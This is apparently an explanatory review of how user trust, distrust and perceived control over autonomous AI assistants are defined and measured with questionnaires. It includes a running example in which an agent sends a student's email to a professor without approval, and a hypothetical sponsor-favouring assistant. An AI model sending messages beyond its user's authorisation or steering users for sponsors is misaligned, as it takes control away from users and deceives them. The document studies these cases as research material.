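# Perceived control and user trust in autonomous AI assistants: how they are measured and whether short interactions can shift them

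## What do trust and perceived control mean when an AI acts for someone?

When an AI assistant acts for someone, trust is roughly the person's willingness to depend on it, and perceived control is their feeling that they can steer or stop it. Engineers and psychologists developed much of this vocabulary by studying autopilots and factory controllers, long before chatbots could do tasks for people, and some of the terms fit the newer systems better than others.

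A student asks an AI assistant to email a professor for clarification about a project. The assistant reads the student's meeting notes, then writes and sends a good email without showing the student a draft. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) reports on students who were given this task with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer. One student had told OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still felt that a person should have reviewed it first.

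That reaction can be consistent because "trusting the assistant" involves more than one judgment. The student could at the same time think well of the assistant's writing, object to its having acted alone, and feel powerless to prevent it.

### From answering to acting

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as sending email or editing files, as well as answering questions. People who get advice from a chatbot can ignore all or part of it before acting, but they give up that final check when they delegate the action to an agent. Pochampally and colleagues point out that they then have to judge whether the agent should have acted at all, as well as whether it did the job correctly. For example, a student can fix a clumsy draft of an email to a professor in a minute, but once an agent has sent it, the words count as the student's own.

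How much an agent does without asking its user first is its autonomy level. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish five levels by the role left to the user. They illustrate the levels with a research task, but the email serves as well:

| Level and user's role | What the user can do | The email to the professor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent when needed | The student writes and sends; the agent suggests wording on request |
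| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning, edits the agent's work, takes over at any time | Student and agent draft together, and the student rewrites any line |
| 3. Consultant | Gives feedback and can pause the agent, but may have no way to take over | The agent drafts, asks what the student wants to stress, and revises |
| 4. Approver | Clears obstacles and signs off consequential actions | The agent writes the whole email and asks for a yes before sending |
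| 5. Observer | Reads the activity log and can shut everything off | The agent writes and sends; the student learns of it afterwards |

When sending the email, the agent in the email case behaved like a level 5 agent, even though the student could type instructions to it before and after. A single label for the whole agent can hide such differences between steps.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent can consult its user before each action, and a weak one can run unsupervised on simple jobs. So a complaint about an agent's autonomy isn't necessarily a complaint about its competence; for example, a student can like the email an agent wrote but dislike that the agent sent it.

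### What trust is

Most researchers start from a definition that comes from the study of workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the person trusting, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". The last clause matters here because it excludes control from the definition of trust. For example, a manager who checks every line of an employee's work may get excellent work but takes little risk on the employee.

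On this account, trust depends on the truster's general readiness to trust and on how the truster sees the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is the wish to do the truster good, aside from any profit in it. Integrity is keeping to principles the truster finds acceptable. Serious doubt about any one of the three can undermine trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a technical specialist whom colleagues trust with analysis but not with contacting an important customer, which is similar to the email case. They conclude that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete unless it specifies what they are being trusted to do.

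The 1995 definition is about a party that seems to act with a will of its own, so it may not apply to software. Benevolence in particular is an odd thing to look for in a factory controller. In *Trust in automation* (2004), the engineers Lee and See reworked the scheme around what an operator might know about a machine. Performance is what the machine does, including how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as they intended. Lee and See match performance to ability, process to integrity and purpose to benevolence.

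The middle pairing is the loosest, since an algorithm that suits the situation is not obviously a principle. But agents may have narrowed the gap. Whether an agent asks before it sends something is part of how it works, and users can also see asking as a principle that the agent keeps or breaks. The student in the email case doubts the agent's integrity but not its ability. Pochampally and colleagues likewise observe that an agent can produce good output without respecting the limits of its authority.

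Researchers also disagree about what kind of mental state trust is. Lee and See define it as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they have something to lose. Mayer and colleagues define it as a willingness, which is closer to an intention. Lee and See worry that if trust counts as an intention, researchers will confuse its effects with those of workload or of an operator's confidence in doing the job by hand. So they separate the steps from belief to behaviour. Beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow.

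The two positions are closer than this suggests. Mayer and colleagues also distinguish being willing to take a risk from taking it, and they propose that people act when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive. Two students who trust an agent equally could then behave differently because one is writing to a friend and the other to a dean. A working definition based on what the two positions share is that trust is a person's willingness to depend on an AI when something could go wrong, based on what they expect of it.

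### Trustworthiness, reliance and calibration

Trustworthiness is how much an AI deserves trust, regardless of how people feel about it. Mayer and colleagues use the word differently, for how the other party appears to the person trusting it. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2024) associates it with properties of the system itself, such as reliability and robustness. This second sense is more useful for judging whether people's trust is justified.

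Reliance means acting on an AI's output or letting the AI act, whether or not the user trusts it. Benk and colleagues point to cases of "reliance without trust". For example, a student with ten minutes to a deadline may let an agent they doubt send an email because otherwise it won't get sent. Conversely, Lee and See mention operators who trust a system but leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

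Researchers separate stated trust, which people report in a questionnaire or interview, from behavioural trust, which an observer infers from what people do, such as following advice or letting an agent act unchecked. This inference is uncertain because a person could make the same click out of confidence or haste.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust or reliance and how good the AI is at the task. Overtrust is more trust than the system's abilities warrant, and distrust, in Lee and See's usage, is less. They also define resolution as how finely trust follows differences in capability, so someone who trusts a poor agent and an excellent one almost equally has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. For example, a person may be right to trust an agent to search a folder but also right not to trust it to write to strangers.

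Users' accounts alone can't establish calibration, because they show how users felt but give no independent check on how well the agent performed. For this reason, *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts about OpenClaw, makes no claims about calibration. One good email to a professor isn't enough evidence either, because an agent that writes such emails well nine times in ten would usually look the same as one that never fails.

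### Which parts of trust could move in half an hour?

Some of a person's trust in an agent exists before they use it. Hoff and Bashir's model, which is widely used in research on self-driving cars, divides trust in automation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust is specific to a moment and setting, and changes with factors such as the difficulty of the task and the person's self-confidence. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* explains that the model divides learned trust into an initial part that exists before use and a dynamic part that forms during use.

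A single session, meaning one sitting of up to about an hour with no return visit, can do little to change dispositional trust. *Remotely seeing is believing*, a paper on how people come to trust machines they observe at a distance, says that dispositional trust can change through long-term experience. Initial learned trust is in place before the first task, although an experimenter can influence it through what participants read beforehand. That leaves situational trust and dynamic learned trust, which using the agent could plausibly change.

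Researchers find situational and learned trust the hardest to keep apart. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, criticise Hoff and Bashir's model on this point, noting that the literature sometimes uses the two terms interchangeably. They propose a simpler division between the expectations people bring to a system and the calibration that happens as they use it. If a student rates their trust two minutes after the agent has sent the email, the rating may reflect something they have learned about the agent, or they may just be momentarily unsettled. Asking again a week later would help to tell which.

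Walker and colleagues also argue that experience should be measured by the number of distinct situations in which a person has seen the system behave, rather than in hours or miles. If that is right, twenty minutes of work on a file search, an email and a timetable might teach a person more about an agent than an afternoon of file searches, and the length of a session is only a rough guide to how much it could change the person's view of the agent.

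### What perceived control is

Perceived control is how far a person feels able to direct, stop or correct what the AI does. These abilities don't always go together. The student directed the agent, in the sense that it did what the prompt described. To stop it, the student would have needed to know when it was about to send the email. Once the professor had received the email, the student couldn't retract it and could at best send another to correct it.

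Walker and colleagues define a closely related idea for drivers, which they call "perceived behavioral control over automation". It is the expectation that the system will drive and that the driver can take back control when necessary or when they feel like it. They extend it to people's belief that they could cope if the automation failed. The idea builds on the theory of planned behaviour, a psychological model that includes people's belief that they have control over what they are doing. Walker and colleagues think Lee and See left that belief out when they drew on the same tradition. Under this definition, a driver can have a lot of perceived control while doing nothing, and so could someone whose agent is working through a long list of chores.

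Actual control is what the person can direct, stop or correct. A user who hasn't been told about an off-switch has actual control but doesn't feel it. People can also feel in control when they aren't, for example when a stop button takes effect only after the message has been sent. Reflexive approval is harder to classify. Feng and colleagues worry that users of level 4 agents will drift into "meaningless rubber stamping". Those users could refuse every time, so they have actual control, but they aren't exercising it.

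Sense of agency is the feeling of being the author of an action and its effects. (Feng and colleagues use "agency" to mean an AI's capacity to form and carry out intentions.) The student's sense of agency is low if they think "it wrote to my professor" and high if they think "I wrote to my professor". Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo (2026), in *Rethinking personhood and agency*, note that a person's sense of agency can fall while their objective control stays the same, and that people can also feel in control when they have none. Sense of agency also differs from perceived control. With a reliable preview, the student may be sure they can stop any email and still not feel like the author of those the assistant sends. Someone who types and sends an email themselves knows they wrote it, even though they can't get it back.

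Self-efficacy is belief in one's own ability to do the task, in this case writing a decent email to a professor. It doesn't depend on the agent, but it affects reliance because a confident writer may see no reason to delegate. It is harder to separate from perceived control where Walker and colleagues include coping with failure, because taking over from an agent that has gone wrong requires both a way to interrupt it and the skill to finish the task.

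### How trust and perceived control come apart

In the email case as it happened, the student's trust could be high and their perceived control low. They have seen the agent write a good message, expect the next one to be good too, and are willing to let it write again. But they also know that they have no control over what happens after they press enter.

If the agent instead shows a draft and waits for approval, a student who thinks it writes stiff, over-polite emails can still use it comfortably, because nothing is sent without their say-so. The student has high perceived control and low trust, but the low trust hardly matters. Mayer and colleagues describe the same pattern between people, who cooperate with someone they distrust because outside controls make betrayal unlikely. They add that strong controls can keep trust from developing, because good behaviour under supervision may be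 attributed to the supervision. If this also applies to software, a preview could make people comfortable with an agent without making them more willing to let it work alone.

Losing control could also lower trust if a user takes an agent's failure to ask as a breach of integrity, and a preview might then restore some of both. Trust and perceived control are separate states that can influence each other, but we can't tell from definitions alone how strong that influence is.

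### Terms for reading the experiments

Suppose a researcher tests that preview with a hundred people who use an email agent, half with the preview and half without. Each person then rates how far they agree with statements such as "I would let this agent write for me again" on a scale of, say, 1 to 5. Averaging the ratings is convenient, but it assumes that the step from 2 to 3 represents the same change in agreement as the step from 4 to 5, which is not quite true.

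This is a between-person comparison, because different people see the two versions. In a within-person comparison, everyone uses both. Comparing each participant's ratings of the two versions removes the noise from people who rate everything highly, but the version they use first can affect how they respond to the second.

If trust averages 3.9 with the preview and 3.4 without it, the difference is half a point. An effect size measures how big such a difference is. A common one, Cohen's *d*, divides the difference between the averages by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual answers. With a standard deviation of 1 point, *d* = (3.9 − 3.4) / 1 = 0.5, conventionally considered a medium effect. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, using a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study.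 With fifty people in each group, the interval for the half-point difference would run from about 0.1 to 0.9. With ten in each, it would run from about −0.4 to 1.4, so the researcher couldn't rule out that the preview has no effect or even lowers trust slightly.

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities go together, from −1 (one rises steadily as the other falls) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1. If people who feel more in control also report more trust, it could be because feeling in control increases trust, because trust makes people feel in control, or because cheerful people rate both highly. A correlation across people also doesn't show whether one person's trust changes when their feeling of control does.

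Mediation means that one thing affects another through a third, as when the preview raises perceived control, which in turn raises trust. Suppose the preview adds 1 point of perceived control, and among people who saw the same version, each extra point of perceived control goes with 0.3 points more trust. The indirect effect is then 1 × 0.3 = 0.3, and the other 0.2 of the half-point difference in trust came about in some other way. The causal claim is weaker than it looks, because only the preview was assigned at random. Random assignment shows that the preview changed perceived control, but the link from perceived control to trust is still only a correlation.

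## Which questionnaires measure trust in an AI, and how sound are they?

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found 30 scales and many single questions. The most popular scale, from 2000, gives consistent answers and separates good AIs from bad ones, but researchers often calculate a single total from it, which mixes two things that are better kept separate. No scale has become established for agents that act.

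### How researchers validate a scale

To measure trust in the email agent, a researcher first writes statements, called items, using theory, older questionnaires or interviews with users. Other people then check the items. For *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024), Cui, Zhuang and colleagues had nine assessors judge whether each of 21 items suited the aspect of trust it was meant to cover, and asked four students to point out unclear wording.

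Next, a few hundred people answer the items, and the researcher runs a factor analysis to find groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. People who agree that the agent writes well will probably also agree that it gets facts right. If their answers to "It asks before it acts" follow a different pattern, the items measure at least two things. An exploratory factor analysis finds the groups in the data, while a confirmatory one tests how closely a proposed grouping reproduces the correlations between items. Scharowski and colleagues used common rules of thumb for a good match: a comparative fit index (CFI) of at least 0.95, and two measures of error, RMSEA below 0.06 and SRMR no higher than 0.08.

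Reliability here means consistency. Its usual measure, Cronbach's alpha, depends on the number of items *k* and their average correlation *r*. In its standardised form,

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

so twelve items with an average correlation of 0.55 give 6.6 / 7.05 = 0.94. Omega is a similar measure that doesn't assume every item reflects the trait equally well. Researchers usually call values above 0.8 good.

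A high alpha doesn't show that the items measure one thing. If a 12-item questionnaire has two groups of items, seven in one and five in the other, and items correlate at 0.7 within each group but only 0.4 between groups, the average correlation across all 66 pairs is 0.54 and alpha is still 0.93.

A questionnaire has convergent validity if its scores correlate with other measures they should be related to. McGrath and colleagues expected people who readily trust machines to give higher trust scores to a particular AI. In the first study, these people did so when the AI had performed well (correlations of 0.41 to 0.67). Readiness to trust other people made no reliable difference in that study, so general scales of trust between humans may be a poor guide to who will trust an AI.

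The remaining test is whether people score an AI that deserves trust differently from one that doesn't. This matters most for studies of short interactions, which need a scale whose scores change when the AI's behaviour gives people a reason to trust it more or less. But researchers usually make the difference between the AIs obvious, so a scale that passes this test might still miss the effect of a small design change.

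### Where the most popular scale came from

Five questionnaires illustrate the main approaches:

| Questionnaire | Items | A sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Jian scale (2000) | 12 | "I am wary of the system" |
| Körber's Trust in Automation, or TiA (2019) | 19 | "The developers take my well-being seriously" |
| Hoffman's scale for explainable AI (2018) | 8 | "The outputs of the [tool] are very predictable" |
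| Short Trust in Automation Scale, or S-TIAS (2025) | 3 | "I can trust the AI assistant" |
| Trust-In-LLMs Index (2025) | 6 | "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine" |

The first of these is also called the Trust between People and Automation scale or the Trust in Automation Scale. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) developed it in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* because they thought earlier questionnaires depended too much on each researcher's theory of trust. They asked seven students of linguistics or English to sort a long list of words, including "loyalty" and "deception", by whether they related to trust. Another 120 people rated how closely the remaining 96 words related to trust or to distrust. A third group judged how similar pairs of words were, and the researchers then grouped the words into clusters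 and wrote a statement for each of 12 clusters.

So the participants rated words, and nobody used the finished statements to rate a machine. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the original article on the scale in 2000, two years after the technical report. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires hosted by George Mason University, give the scale 46% on their checklist for scale development. They note that the article doesn't define trust or give a reliability figure for the scale, and that it is unclear whether the statements were ever tested.

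McGrath and colleagues later did much of the missing work. They gave the scale to two groups of 270 Americans who had read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or another AI application that served its user well or badly. Alpha was 0.94 in both studies. Trust was much higher for the better AI in all six comparisons, with effect sizes (*d*) between 1.5 and 2.5. One weak item is "I am familiar with the system", which correlated with the rest of the scale at only 0.33 to 0.39. This makes sense because people can be very familiar with a system they distrust.

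*Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* presents evidence that the survey skews answers towards the positive end. It also counts at least 100 reports that used the survey unaltered. A bias that affects every condition equally would have little effect on a comparison between two versions of an agent, but it would matter more if someone took an average of 5 out of 7 as proof that users trust a product.

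### Are trust and distrust opposites?

Five of the 12 Jian items express distrust and seven express trust. Researchers often reverse the distrust answers, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and average all 12. This scoring makes sense if distrust is the low end of trust, which Jian and colleagues concluded from a correlation of about −0.95 between ratings of trust and distrust.

However, every data point in that correlation was a word. The more closely raters associated a word with trust, the less closely other raters associated it with distrust. This is good evidence that "trust" and "distrust" have opposite meanings, but weak evidence about whether one person can feel both at once. "Happy" and "sad" are opposites, for example, but someone leaving a job they loved may feel both.

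Scharowski and colleagues tested the question on people's ratings of AI. Their 1,485 participants, all living in the United States, each watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One of the two AIs behaved well and the other behaved badly. The chatbot answered basic questions either correctly or absurdly (in one case it said that the sky is brown), and the car either drove safely through a city or seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. After each video, the participants filled in the Jian scale with "AI" in place of "system".

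The single factor failed on every index, with a CFI of 0.887, an RMSEA of 0.157 and an SRMR of 0.085. Separate factors for trust and distrust did better, at 0.952, 0.103 and 0.051. The RMSEA is still well above the recommended 0.06, so two factors describe the answers better than one without describing them perfectly. Both sets of items were consistent, with an alpha of 0.94 for trust and 0.88 for distrust. Both also responded strongly to what the AI had done:

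| What participants watched | Average trust (1–7) | Average distrust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, correct answers | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Chatbot, wrong answers | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Car, safe drive | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Car, pedestrian at risk | 2.06 | 4.95 |

The AI's behaviour accounted for 45% of the variation in trust scores and 41% in distrust scores. Whether the AI was a chatbot or a car made little difference. The chatbot that got everything right averaged only 4.57, which is a reason not to expect a faultless AI to score 7.

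Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, far from a perfect −1. This figure overstates how closely the two are linked within a person's view of one AI, because it pools the good videos with the bad ones, which pushed the scores in opposite directions. The published averages and spreads imply a correlation of only about −0.5 among people who had watched the same video. Positive emotion also correlated with trust at 0.41 but with distrust at only −0.17. If distrust were simply the reverse of trust, those two correlations would be about the same size.

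A total score hides this. If *T* is a person's average on the seven trust items and *D* their average on the five distrust items, then

total = (7*T* + 5(8 − *D*)) / 12

Someone who scores 5 on both kinds of item gets (35 + 15) / 12 = 4.17. Someone who scores 4 on both gets (28 + 20) / 12 = 4.00. Someone who has never used the system and answers 1 to every item gets 3.50. These scores differ only because the questionnaire has more items of one kind than the other. With six of each, all three people would score exactly 4.

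The student whose agent emailed a professor could easily score 5 on both trust and distrust, expecting the agent to write well but wary of what it might send next. A designer who saw only the combined score of 4.17 might conclude that the student was lukewarm about the agent and try to improve its prose, when the student wanted it to ask before sending. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to average items 1 to 5 as distrust and items 6 to 12 as trust, and never to combine the two.

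Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge a serious objection to their reading of the data. All the distrust items are negative statements about the AI, and all the trust items are positive ones. Some people misread negative statements, and some agree with almost anything. Either habit could make the items fall into two groups even if trust and distrust were one thing. The person with 5 on both might be ambivalent, or might just tend to agree with statements. Scharowski and colleagues reply that theories of trust give independent reasons to separate the two. That is a good argument for trying to measure distrust, but it can't show that these five items measure it. A better test would add some statements that break the pattern, such as "I would hesitate to depend on this agent" for low trust and "It is wise to keep an eye on this agent" for distrust.

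McGrath and colleagues found the same two groups of items but judged the scale fit to measure trust as a single score, because its overall alpha was high. Alpha would be high with one factor or two, though, as the example with 66 pairs shows, and they didn't report a test of the one-factor model. It is safer to report a separate average for each group. Participants answer the same twelve items either way, and anyone who wants the total can calculate it from the two averages.

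### Scales that start from a theory

Unlike the Jian scale, Körber's TiA starts from a definition of trust, adapted from Mayer and colleagues. Its 19 items cover six topics. Three match the machine's performance, process and purpose in Lee and See's scheme, and the others are familiarity, a general readiness to trust, and trust in the system itself. Körber asks about the developers' goodwill rather than the machine's. That suits commercial AI agents, whose users may reasonably wonder whether a company designed the agent to serve them or to sell them something.

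Many of these items measure possible causes of trust. Someone can agree with "I already know similar systems" and trust none of them, so an average of all 19 items would be hard to interpret. In the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), reviewers give the scale 62%, with credit for its definition and for reporting reliability and validity. They also note that the analysis doesn't cover two items that Körber added after it was complete. Cui and colleagues point out that only 58 people took part in the assessment of the scale's reliability and validity.

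Cui and colleagues' work on a Chinese scale raises a problem for measuring change. Before people had used a system, 14 items fell into two groups. After use, 11 items fell into three, close to Lee and See's performance, process and purpose. If experience teaches people to make new distinctions, subtracting a "before" score from an "after" score compares two slightly different things. But the products might explain the difference, because Cui and colleagues asked about different ones at the two stages. In the driving studies, for instance, the "before" products were automated cars and the "after" product was satellite navigation on a phone. Giving the same people the same items about the same agent before and after use would test this.

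In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) developed a trust scale for AI systems that explain their outputs. They compared existing questionnaires, found that many items overlapped, and reduced them to eight. Most of the eight come from a scale for cruise control. Several are about getting correct answers, and one is about speed. Hoffman and colleagues intended the scale for people with considerable experience of a system, which makes it an awkward choice for measuring trust in the first ten minutes with a new agent.

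Hoffman and colleagues didn't test their trust scale, although in the same paper they tested another scale, for satisfaction with explanations. They inferred that the trust scale was reliable because it resembled the Jian scale and one other, and said that the Jian scale had been shown to be highly reliable. The HRI Scale Database's reviewers found no reliability figure in the original article on the Jian scale. Hoffman's scale may still be reliable, given the high alphas that others later reported for the Jian scale, but reliability has to be checked for each set of items. Scharowski and colleagues did collect data on Hoffman's scale alongside their main study and put the results in their supplementary materials.

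### A scale for language models

Large language models (LLMs) are the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents. In *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) argue that scales for simpler machines miss what is different about software that converses. They based their Trust-In-LLMs Index on a theory that divides trust between colleagues into an emotional bond and a reasoned judgement of competence. Before giving the eight original items to people, they tested them by having GPT-4 answer in the role of human participants.

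De Duro and colleagues then surveyed 1,000 people in the United States, but analysed the scale's structure only on the 521 who had used an LLM. They dropped two of the eight items because they didn't belong clearly to either of the two factors, closeness and reliance. The remaining six fitted a two-factor model very well in a separate part of the sample (CFI = 0.995, RMSEA = 0.046). "Reliance" here is an attitude that people report, which may not match whether they act on an LLM's output. In the exploratory analysis of all eight items, the two factors correlated at 0.77 and some statistics supported a single factor, so the choice of two depended partly on theory.

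The most interesting item for research on agents is "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine". De Duro and colleagues note that its opening suggests high trust but its ending suggests low trust, and that people may have responded to the opening alone. They kept the item and count agreement as more trust. But the item is also about control. A user who lets an agent send email unreviewed no longer has the last word, so they could disagree with the item and score lower on trust.

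The index also measures trust in LLMs in general. Researchers can use it to compare younger with older people, or users with non-users, as De Duro and colleagues did. It isn't suited to measuring whether someone trusts one email agent more than another, or trusts the same agent less after it makes a mistake.

### One question, three or twelve?

Long questionnaires interrupt people. Measuring trust after each of six short tasks takes 72 answers per person with the 12-item Jian scale, 18 with a three-item scale and six with a single question. According to McGrath and colleagues, the full scale may influence how people interact with an AI, so researchers typically use it only at the end of a task or block. A single measurement at the end can't show when trust rose or fell. Hoffman and colleagues recommended repeated measurement in 2018, and *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight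 in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes occasional trust questions at checkpoints, alongside a record of what people hand over to the AI and take back.

Shorter scales are noisier. If items correlate at 0.55 on average, a single item has a reliability of about 0.55, compared with 0.94 for twelve. Noise shrinks the observed effect, which equals the true effect multiplied by the square root of the reliability. If a preview truly raised trust by *d* = 0.5, the observed effect would be about 0.48 with twelve items and 0.37 with one. For an 80% chance of detecting it, a researcher would need roughly 67 people per group with twelve items and 114 with one.

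In data from McGrath and colleagues, the single item "I can trust the system" correlated at between 0.84 and 0.91 with the total score on the full scale. They combined it with "I am confident in the AI assistant" and "The AI assistant is reliable" to make the S-TIAS, which they tested in two further studies with about 90 people answering each version. Participants read about an assistant that had helped them choose a phone plan. Trust on the short scale averaged 2.66 when the assistant had recommended a bad plan and 5.22 when it had recommended a good one. The difference was smaller on the full scale, with averages of 3.45 and 5.05, presumably because it includes items such as familiarity that have little to do with the quality of the advice.

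The alpha of the S-TIAS was 0.97, which for three items implies an average correlation of about 0.92. At that level, the items are close to paraphrases of one another. Asking the same thing three times protects against a slip or a misreading, but it doesn't cover more of what trust involves, and one of the three would have done nearly as well here. (The stark contrast between good and bad advice also inflates the correlations, so the items might come apart more in ordinary use.)

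Scharowski and colleagues advise against measuring complex ideas with single questions, and note that researchers often invent a question for one study, so the results can't be compared with others. Researchers could easily fix the second problem by all using the same question. A reasonable design for a single session would be to ask one standard question after each task and give the full Jian scale, scored as two averages, at the end.

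### Do words made for machinery cover an agent that acts?

*Understanding dimensions of trust in AI through quantitative cognition* notes that there is no universally accepted scale even for AI in general, and the situation is worse for agents. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) describes a newer scale, but it covers AI that generates content. The item pool for this scale included 63 items from earlier scales for automation, service robots and human relationships, supplemented by 12 interviews and two group discussions about people's experiences with generative AI.

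Researchers who study agents therefore borrow items or write their own. Khan, Ali and Huang (2026), in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, built an assistant that watches a person explore data and decides whether to help directly, ask first or stay silent. They measured their 16 participants' trust with an adapted S-TIAS and wrote separate questions about whether the assistant stepped in at appropriate moments. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asks people, for each of a range of activities, how much they trust an AI agent, a human worker and a team of both. Pochampally and colleagues wanted to know whether dissatisfaction with OpenClaw came from errors or from the agent exceeding its authority, and wrote their own approval items.

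The email to the professor shows why they had to. The agent did a good job, but the student felt someone should have reviewed its work. On the Jian scale, the student could call the agent reliable and dependable. It wasn't deceptive, since it did what the prompt described, and the outcome wasn't harmful. The student's unease could show up in three items: being wary of the system, being suspicious of its "intent, action, or output", and doubting that it has integrity. None of these identifies the problem, since a student who was wary because the agent gets names wrong would give the same answers. Hoffman and colleagues also object that nobody has explained what it means for a machine to act with integrity.

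The S-TIAS leaves out all three of these items. McGrath and colleagues noticed that their short scale had lost integrity, and suggested that people judge an AI mainly on its performance. They also tested whether the scale could still detect a lack of integrity, and found that trust averaged 2.92 for an assistant that favoured paying sponsors and 5.30 for an honest one. But in their story, the dishonest assistant also left the customer with a plan that was more expensive than necessary, so participants may have marked it down for the bad deal rather than its dishonesty. To separate the two, the story would need an assistant that finds the ideal plan but signs the contract without asking.

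An item for that case might be "The agent does only what I have authorised" or "The agent checks with me when it isn't sure I would want something done". Nobody has established whether such items would group with those measuring trust, distrust or perceived control. Factor analysis on a few hundred users of real agents could answer that. Until then, researchers who add such items should report them separately, because averaging them with "reliable" and "dependable" could give a high trust score to an agent that does its tasks well but oversteps its authority.

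## How is the feeling of control measured?

Researchers measure the feeling of control by asking people about a task they have just done, giving them a general questionnaire about their sense of agency, or inferring the feeling from how they judge short delays. Direct questions suit studies of AI agents best, but there seems to be no validated scale of perceived control over an agent, so researchers write their own items, which often measure different things. People can feel more in control even when fewer of their actions have an effect, so researchers need to record separately what users could actually do.

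### Asking people directly

The simplest method is to have people rate statements about control after using a system. Amin, Dutoit and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* with Atelier, an image editor in which Claude Opus 4.7 turns a request such as "make the leaves pop" into a few sliders with suggested settings. Twelve experienced image editors worked on one photo with the AI's sliders and on another with ordinary controls. They then rated statements including "I felt in control of the editing process" and "I could predict what each control would do before I used it". They also rated whether "it was easy to undo or adjust" changes they didn't like.

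These statements cover whether a person can direct the process, predict what the system will do and undo its effects. The same person may agree with some of them and disagree with others. For example, the student whose agent emailed a professor had directed the agent but couldn't take the email back.

Participants felt less in control with the AI's sliders than with the ordinary controls (*p* = 0.046, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up about 5% of the time if the sliders had no effect). This is weak evidence, because the study had only twelve participants and many other measures. In a direct comparison, six participants felt more in control with the ordinary controls, three felt more in control with the AI's sliders, and three saw no difference. Yet eleven of the twelve preferred the AI version overall, so people may accept feeling somewhat less in control in return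 for other benefits.

Other studies use the term "perceived control" for different questions. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026), which describes an AI that helps people browse a feed, measures it with four items, including "I felt in control of the browsing direction" and "Content changes matched my expectations". Someone could agree with the second just because the recommendations were good. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), the items are all about personal data, such as having control over "how personal information is used by this AI agent". A user could agree with all of them and still be unable to stop the agent from sending an email.

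Small changes in wording can also affect the results. Wang and Pushkarna (2026), in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, had eight colleagues spend half an hour with a tool that shows an AI's assumptions about a prompt before it generates an image, story or video. The participants rated the tool's effect from 1 (diminished) to 5 (augmented), with 3 meaning no change. The average was 4.09 for sense of agency, 3.89 for control, 3.22 for ownership and 2.75 for authorship. The tool's effect could therefore look like a gain or a loss depending on which word a researcher chose, although eight people are too few to establish how far these ratings differ in general.

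The timing of the question also matters, because people usually rate their control after they know the outcome. In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018) asked people to steer a dot to a target that kept changing colour unpredictably. Each attempt succeeded or failed depending on the target's colour when the dot arrived, so successes and failures felt almost identical until then. People still reported more control after successes. A student might likewise feel more in control of an email agent after a friendly reply from the professor than after an irritated one. Researchers could reduce this effect by asking before the reply arrives.

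Within-person comparisons have another weakness. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, warn that people who notice several experimental conditions tend to rate them differently, even if they felt equally in control in all of them.

### Does the Sense of Agency Scale measure a trait or a state?

A ready-made questionnaire would avoid some of these problems, and the best known is the Sense of Agency Scale (Tapal, Oren and colleagues, 2017). Its original 13 statements are about a person's life in general, such as "I am in full control of what I do" and "Nothing I do is actually voluntary". Answers from 236 people in a student participant pool fell into two groups, which the researchers called positive and negative agency. The two correlated at −0.39. A second sample of 408 people supported this grouping, but only after the researchers dropped two of the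 statements.

The Sense of Agency Scale measures a lasting trait. When 91 of the original participants answered it again two months later, their scores from the two rounds correlated at 0.78 for positive agency and 0.74 for negative agency. *A German translation and validation of the sense of agency scale* (Bart, Wenke and Rieger, 2023) reports moderate stability for the German version. *A Turkish translation and validation of the Sense of Agency Scale (SoAS-TR)* (Çakmak, Uygun and colleagues, 2026) also treats the scale as a measure of general beliefs about agency.

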